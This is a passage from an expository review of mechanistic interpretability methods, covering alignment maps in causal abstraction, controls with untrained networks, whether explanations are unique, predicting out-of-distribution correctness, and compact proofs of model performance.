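Another option is to permit any map but prefer simple ones. Researchers had the same argument about probes, because a complex probe may memorise the answers instead of finding what the network encodes. Some proposed checking how much a probe could memorise, others measuring accuracy against complexity, and others scoring a probe by the length of its description. Sutter and colleagues observe that this debate was never resolved. There is no agreed way to weigh accuracy against simplicity, so researchers can't say whether a rotation with 90 per cent accuracy is better evidence than a two-layer map with 100 per cent. A preference for simplicity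 also counts against complicated encodings that a network actually uses. At the very least, the map should count as part of the explanation. Anyone who reports that the recoded circuit runs the standard algorithm should add that the map performs the last comparison.

A more direct check is to test the map on held-out inputs, which were not used to train it. The map in the proof is in effect an enormous lookup table, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. But the high scores on untrained models already came from held-out inputs. These test sentences were new but reused names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even their complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the reversible network still scored perfectly and the rotation did reasonably well.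 The paper's main discussion mentions only the failure, and the contrast with the trained model appears in an appendix.

Changing the names therefore distinguished a model that could do the task from one that could not. It is less clear whether such a test can distinguish a right algorithm from a wrong one, because the experiment tried only one algorithm. In the task with three pairs, the wrong algorithm passed with a flexible map even though every test used new random objects. Someone also has to decide which differences make an input new enough, and the theorem gives no criterion for this.

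Researchers can also run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If a map can align random weights with an algorithm, its success on the trained network is not evidence of what training produced. Makelov and colleagues ran a similar check by replacing the weights of one MLP with random numbers. Searching an untrained copy takes little compute, and it would have ruled out the eight-layer maps in the original test with shared names.

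Passing this control does not show that the algorithm is right. In an ordinary trained network, a wrong algorithm may fit partly because it resembles the right one, as the scores of 65 and 75 per cent suggest. Researchers also cannot simply subtract the untrained score from the trained one, because the result would be negative for the two smallest Pythia models, even though they could not do the task with or without training. Linear maps in earlier studies sometimes scored above chance on random networks, so researchers must still judge how large a difference is convincing.

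Philosophers have suggested a different kind of restriction, such as counting only "natural" parts of a system, or first using an independent theory to settle what its states represent. Geiger and colleagues object that these restrictions need a justification beyond prediction and control under intervention, since even the strangest translation provides both. They look to generalisation instead, and expect the right limits to differ between kinds of system and between tasks.

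The restrictions are more convincing together. The alignment between the trained 410-million-parameter model and the indirect-object algorithm holds reasonably well with a rotation, still holds when the names are changed, and disappears when the weights are random. A lookup table would not pass all of these tests. Whether a rival algorithm would also pass them has not been tested.

### Whether a network has only one correct explanation

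Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim that each network has only one ur-explanation, or ideal description of its computations. To support this, they adapt Putnam's no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science in an appendix. That argument holds that scientific theories are probably approximately true, because their accurate predictions about new cases would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth.

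They apply this reasoning twice. First, they argue that a network's accurate predictions on new data would be a miracle if its internal states did not capture real regularities, so the network must contain an explanation for researchers to find. Second, if a researcher's account predicts the network's states at every layer, and those states meet Harding's conditions for representing something, they argue that this success would also be a miracle unless the account were close to the network's own explanation.

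The appendix then concludes in one sentence, without a separate argument, that ur-explanations are unique. The no-miracles argument cannot establish this, because it leads from an account's success to its approximate truth, and two different accounts may be equally successful. The theorem also weakens the second application of the no-miracles argument. With an unrestricted map, any algorithm for the task can predict the result of every exchange, and this success is no miracle because the map was built to produce it. The argument remains strong only for predictions that were not used to choose the map.

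According to Sutter and colleagues, Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different parts of a network's states. Circuits were not unique in the exclusive-or experiments either, where several subcircuits gave the right answer on every input.

This can happen even with very simple maps. Suppose a network copies a, b and c into three hidden units and then adds all three in one step. Three accounts of the network each start with a different partial sum, which corresponds to a direction in the hidden layer. The direction for a + b is halfway between the first two units. In this table, the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 6, 9).

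| First step in the account | Hidden state after patching along its direction | Output | Account's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | (4.5, 5.5, 3) | 13 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| b + c | (1, 7, 8) | 16 | 1 + 15 = 16 |
| a + c | (5.5, 2, 7.5) | 15 | 13 + 2 = 15 |

All three accounts predict the result of every exchange correctly. They use rotations as their maps, work on new numbers, and would fail on an untrained copy that did not return sums. None of the restrictions therefore rules them out, even though the network never adds two of the numbers before adding the third. If the network copied the numbers through a second hidden layer before adding them, each partial sum could also be found in either layer, so the same algorithm would fit the network in two places.

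Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that they require an explanation to match the network's causal structure at every stage. The account that adds all three numbers at once does this. The others insert a step that has no stage of its own in the network, and they omit the fact that the hidden layer also holds the numbers separately. In a network this small, only one account meets the stricter requirement.

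In a large network, the same requirement tends to lead to a complete trace of the computation. Every network has such a trace for each input, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not regard it as a good explanation, because it is neither short nor illuminating. Any shorter explanation must leave something out, and they think that what it should keep depends on its readers' concepts as well as its purpose. A computation may therefore have only one complete trace but many accurate summaries.

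Whether two summaries conflict depends on what they claim. It is true of the copying network that "changing the hidden layer along this direction has the effect of changing a + b", and the same statement about b + c is also true. But the claim that the network adds a and b first is false, even if interventions give the results it predicts.

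## When a true description of the computation explains the behaviour

A complete copy of a network's weights is a perfectly faithful description, since it determines every internal state and the result of every intervention. But it does not help anyone understand why the network turned down a loan application. The third form of the objection is that, more generally, a description can explain very little even when it is true and every part it names is causally active.

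*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), a companion to their paper on explanatory faithfulness, uses the full trace of a network's computation on one input as an example. For GPT-2 small, the trace behind a single predicted word contains more than 100 million multiplications. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept the trace as a valid explanation because it describes real parts of the model and an unbroken chain of causes. It is also a formal proof that the network gives that output for that input. They still consider it a poor explanation because it is long, treats every input separately and predicts nothing new. Most of its details also matter little, since a small change to one weight rarely affects the network's performance.

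### Implementing an algorithm and explaining an ability

Geiger and colleagues similarly hold that causal abstraction is enough for a network to implement an algorithm, but not for the algorithm to be a good explanation of what the network does. They find it hard to imagine what more anyone could demand of an explanation that only had to cover a fixed set of inputs and outputs for one system at one moment. But people have almost always seen the system handle only a small sample of inputs, and want to know what it will do with others or after further training.

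Suppose a child can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces are alike. One hypothesis is that the child compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. If so, a child who can tell an up arrow from a down arrow should also be able to compare a pair of shapes with a pair of arrows, because only the first step involves anything new. If the child fails, the original test did not measure a general ability, and the state that seemed to represent "same" did so only for certain objects.

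The recoded circuit from the discussion of alignment maps shows how an implementation can lack this reach. Suppose its single rule is a stored table that takes in all four objects at once. To handle arrows in the second pair, the circuit would need new entries for every combination of those arrows with a first pair, even if it could already tell arrows apart. Someone who believed it ran the standard algorithm would expect it to need much less new learning. Geiger and colleagues see little hope of generalisation when the states that stand for an algorithm's variables are "sufficiently foreign to the way the system itself works".

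A less accurate account can be the better explanation. Suppose a network correctly judges whether two objects are the same, except for one pair of different objects that it treats as the same. An algorithm that includes this exception matches the network exactly, so strictly speaking the network implements that algorithm and not the standard one. Geiger and colleagues point out that the standard algorithm may still explain more. It is simpler, and it lets us describe the exceptional case as a mistake, in which the network misrepresents the pair, rather than as part of the rule.

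### Predicting correct answers on unfamiliar inputs

If a causal account explains an ability, it should help to predict where the ability will hold. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this on five tasks with Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one task, the model decides whether a price lies between two others. The proposed algorithm checks the price against each limit and answers yes if both checks pass. Replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign should not affect this algorithm, but changing the currency format reduced the model's accuracy from 96 to 91 per cent.

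The researchers wanted to identify which answers to such altered prompts were correct. For each task they took an algorithm from earlier work and used distributed alignment search to find where the model stores its variables on familiar prompts. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, then has three steps:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and save the part of its state that should hold the variable.
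2. Patch this part into runs on several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
3. Measure how well the patched runs give the answers that the algorithm predicts.

In the indirect-object task, for example, the variable is whether the answer is the first or the second name. If the model gave the first name in the new sentence, the patch should make it give the first name in the familiar sentences too. The more reliably this happens, the higher the probability the method assigns to the original answer being correct.

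Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's own confidence and with probes they trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored each method by its AUC-ROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. The table shows four of the ten altered settings and the better confidence measure for each.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Probe at end of prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
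|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency format | 96%, 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Indirect object, names from another language | 98%, 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Factual recall, different examples in the prompt | 90%, 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice, distracting text added | 65%, 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings and scored 13.84 per cent higher on average than earlier methods. Its advantage was smaller on familiar prompts. On unaltered multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence scored slightly higher, at 0.81 against 0.79. This may be because the researchers knew little about how the model answers these questions beyond the shared format.

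These results are good evidence that the causes of correct answers on familiar prompts often remain the causes on altered ones. But the method has to run the model on the new prompt first, so it checks an answer the model has already given. Nobody could use the algorithm alone to predict which prompts would cause trouble. A low score suggests the model has departed from the algorithm but does not show what it did instead.

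Huang and colleagues also found that some states in earlier layers had an interchange-intervention accuracy close to 100 per cent but poorly predicted whether the model's answer was right. They think the model computes these variables easily, whether or not it answers correctly. The variables cause the output, but they do not explain why some answers are right and others wrong. When two states pass the causal test about equally well, the researchers suggest preferring the one that better predicts correctness.

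### Compositional states and new combinations

McCoy and colleagues raise a related question about their own results. If networks encode words and positions systematically, why do they often handle new combinations badly? In an earlier study, Kim and Linzen trained networks to translate English sentences into representations of their meaning. When "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject in the training sentences, the networks often made mistakes on sentences where it was the object. This is surprising if a network can represent "hedgehog" as an object by combining what it has learned about the word with what it has learned about grammatical objects.

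McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop systematic states only for the combinations in its training data. Their illustration is word2vec, an early system that stores one vector for each word in a table. Researchers reported that its vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", was close to its vector for "queen". Later studies questioned this result, and McCoy and colleagues assume it only for the sake of argument. Some invented numbers show how it would work:

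- man = [0, 1], woman = [0, −1], king = [3, 1], queen = [3, −1]
- king − man + woman = [3, 1] − [0, 1] + [0, −1] = [3, −1]

Now suppose the training text never contains the word "queen". The entry for "queen" keeps its random starting value, say [0.4, 0.2]. The sum still comes to [3, −1], but looking up "queen" gives [0.4, 0.2].

In the trained table, the formula holds for all four entries, so subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives "queen". If someone changed "king" into "queen" this way, a later network that uses the table would also respond correctly. But the system never computes an entry with this sum. Training adjusts each entry separately, and the entries line up because of regularities in how people use the words. The formula describes the result of training but doesn't provide a procedure that the system could apply to a new word.

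The experiments with withheld pairs do not rule out the same explanation for the networks that McCoy and colleagues studied, because the researchers withheld those pairs only from their formula. The experiments also leave open whether larger networks resemble the table in this respect. Researchers could test this by training a network without ever showing it "hedgehog" as an object, calculating the missing state from the formula, and patching it in when the word appears in that position. If the network then succeeded, that would mean that its later layers could already use the new combination but its earlier layers had failed to build it. If it still failed, building the right state would not be enough.

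### Simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary

Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on the philosophy of science to compare explanations that are already valid. They list explanatory virtues, which are properties they regard as signs that an explanation is true, and consider three of them the most important.

Simplicity can mean naming few entities, having a short description, or being the output of a short computer program. These measures can rank explanations differently, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that choosing the right one for neural networks is an open problem. Fruitfulness is the probability that an explanation gives to data that were not available when someone devised it. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase this quantity:

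- log(accuracy) − complexity

Accuracy here means the probability the explanation gives to the data it was fitted to. If the logarithm is base 2 and complexity is in bits, a special case that takes 10 bits to describe is worth adding only if it makes the data more than 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable.

The physicist David Deutsch compares two explanations of winter. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad while her daughter visits Hades. The myth is testable and false, since it implies that winter comes everywhere at once. But a story about different gods would have made the same predictions. The tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to replace as an explanation, and it correctly implies that the northern and southern hemispheres have opposite seasons.

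The formula captures this contrast only indirectly. Replacing Demeter with another goddess changes neither the myth's accuracy nor its complexity, so the formula does not penalise the myth for allowing that edit. It does penalise the myth for including gods at all, because "it gets cold once a year" makes the same prediction in fewer words. It likewise penalises an account of the three-number adder that includes the unused a + b, because removing this step changes no prediction about the output.

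### Two accounts of one small network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi motivate their list with a disagreement over a network with one hidden layer that combines permutations. A permutation can be pictured as a shuffle of five cards. There are 120 such shuffles, and the network has to output the one that has the same effect as two performed in a row.

Each shuffle can be represented as a matrix, and multiplying two of these matrices corresponds to performing one shuffle after the other. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, proposes that the network turns the shuffles into matrices, multiplies them in its hidden layer and turns the result back into a shuffle.

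Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and concluded that it sorts shuffles into classes (cosets) according to where they move particular cards. One of their examples is a hidden unit that helps to check whether the combined shuffle moves the card in place 5 to place 1. Suppose the first shuffle moves that card to place j, and the second shuffle moves whatever is in place k to place 1. The card reaches place 1 only if j = k. The unit adds one number for each shuffle and replaces a negative total with 0:

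| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number added if j is this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number added if k is this place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If j and k are both 2, the total is −2 + 2 = 0. If j is 4 and k is 2, the total is 2 + 2 = 4, which means the card ends up elsewhere. If j is 2 and k is 4, the total is −4 and the unit outputs 0, so the network needs a second unit with the signs reversed to detect this case. Similar units for all 25 combinations of starting and finishing places are enough to identify the combined shuffle.

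The virtues do not clearly favour either account. The matrix account is shorter and has wider scope. Chughtai and colleagues present it as a method for any finite group and treat an earlier explanation of networks that learned modular addition as a special case. The coset account is harder to vary. If the second number in the bottom row were 3 instead of 2, the unit would output 1 when j and k are both 2 and would wrongly count against the right answer. The claim that the hidden layer multiplies matrices restricts the value of any one unit much less.

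Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure in the weights that both accounts had missed. The matrices act by moving a small set of points onto one another. For shuffles of five cards, these can be five evenly spaced points in a four-dimensional space, which represent the five places. A direction in that space gives each point a number, much like the numbers in the table. Each hidden unit computes the difference between two of these numbers, which is zero when the points coincide. When the difference is positive, the unit lowers the scores of answers that would have made the points coincide. This account explains why one group of researchers found matrices and the other found classes.

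### Compact proofs

Wu and colleagues also wanted to score the accounts without relying on anyone's sense of what makes a good explanation. They used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) that turns an explanation into a proof that a network is right on at least a certain share of its inputs.

A computer program uses the network's weights and the explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. This minimum must hold even if the explanation is wrong, so the program assumes the worst about anything in the network that the explanation leaves out. A good explanation lets the program calculate a minimum close to the network's true accuracy with little computation.

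Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found that the models attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copy the number that gets the most attention. The researchers built 102 proof strategies that used different amounts of this explanation.

| Proof | How it works | Average guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
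|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | runs the model on every input | 99.92% | about 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | checks only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | about 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | uses the whole explanation to check still fewer cases | 70.2% | about 2²¹ |

The brute-force proof covers all 64⁴ inputs, almost 17 million, and needs no explanation of how the model works. The cubic proof relies on a theorem that if a transformer of this type is right on certain simpler inputs, it must also be right on inputs that mix their numbers. Compared with brute force, the cubic proof reduces computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

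Some of the shortest proofs replace the model's attention scores with a simplified version that depends only on the size of the number being attended to. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee also tended to be higher when the explanation was more faithful, meaning that the model's real attention scores were closer to the simplified version.

A weak guarantee is harder to interpret. The models were right 99.92 per cent of the time, but the proof guaranteed only 70.2 per cent because it allowed for worst-case errors in small details that the explanation omits. These worst-case errors can add up quickly. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the worst possible combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why small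 errors do not accumulate.

For the shuffling network, Wu and colleagues used their explanation to build an idealised version of the network and calculated how far its score for the right answer exceeds the next best score. Because of the symmetry they had found, this margin is the same for all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. They then calculated a limit on how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the difference is too small to overturn the margin, the real network must also give the right answer.

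This proof ran three times faster than checking every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the trained networks. Neither of the earlier accounts alone yielded a useful guarantee. The result strongly supports the combined account for nearly half the networks. For the others, the explanation may be incomplete, or the proof may underestimate their accuracy.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend compact proofs because the method favours explanations that are both accurate and simple. (Jaburi also worked on the shuffling study.) They acknowledge that in 2025 nobody knew how to get informative guarantees for much larger models. The method also needs a task with definite right answers and a stated distribution of inputs, which makes it hard to apply to ordinary conversation. The guarantee covers only those inputs, so it does not measure fruitfulness.

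### Whether a causal account owes anything more

Someone could accept all these distinctions but deny that they bear on faithfulness. On this view, a faithful explanation only has to identify what made the difference to the output. An engineer who asks why a model misread a particular scan yesterday wants to know the causes. The answer would be just as true if it didn't help predict how the model will behave after its next round of training.

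Faithfulness should be judged separately from simplicity, because otherwise a neat but false story could outrank a complicated true one. That would be close to the confusion between plausible and faithful explanations that Jacovi and Goldberg criticised. Explanations can also help observers predict a model's behaviour for reasons other than faithfulness. For example, explanations written by a different model helped observers almost as much as the model's own. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise require an explanation to be valid before its virtues count.

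The claim that a causal account need not meet any further requirement is less convincing when the account is an algorithm. If the alignment map between the network and the algorithm is unrestricted, the causal test cannot distinguish between competing algorithms. Performance on new inputs is one obvious way to help choose between them.

People also tend to claim more than they have tested. "This network compares the objects within each pair" normally implies that it also does so for untested pairs. If the network fails on arrows that it can tell apart, the claim is false as a general account, however well the algorithm matched the network's states on shapes and faces. That failure would not refute the narrower claim that the network compared the shapes and faces in the test, but that claim gives no reason to expect success with arrows.
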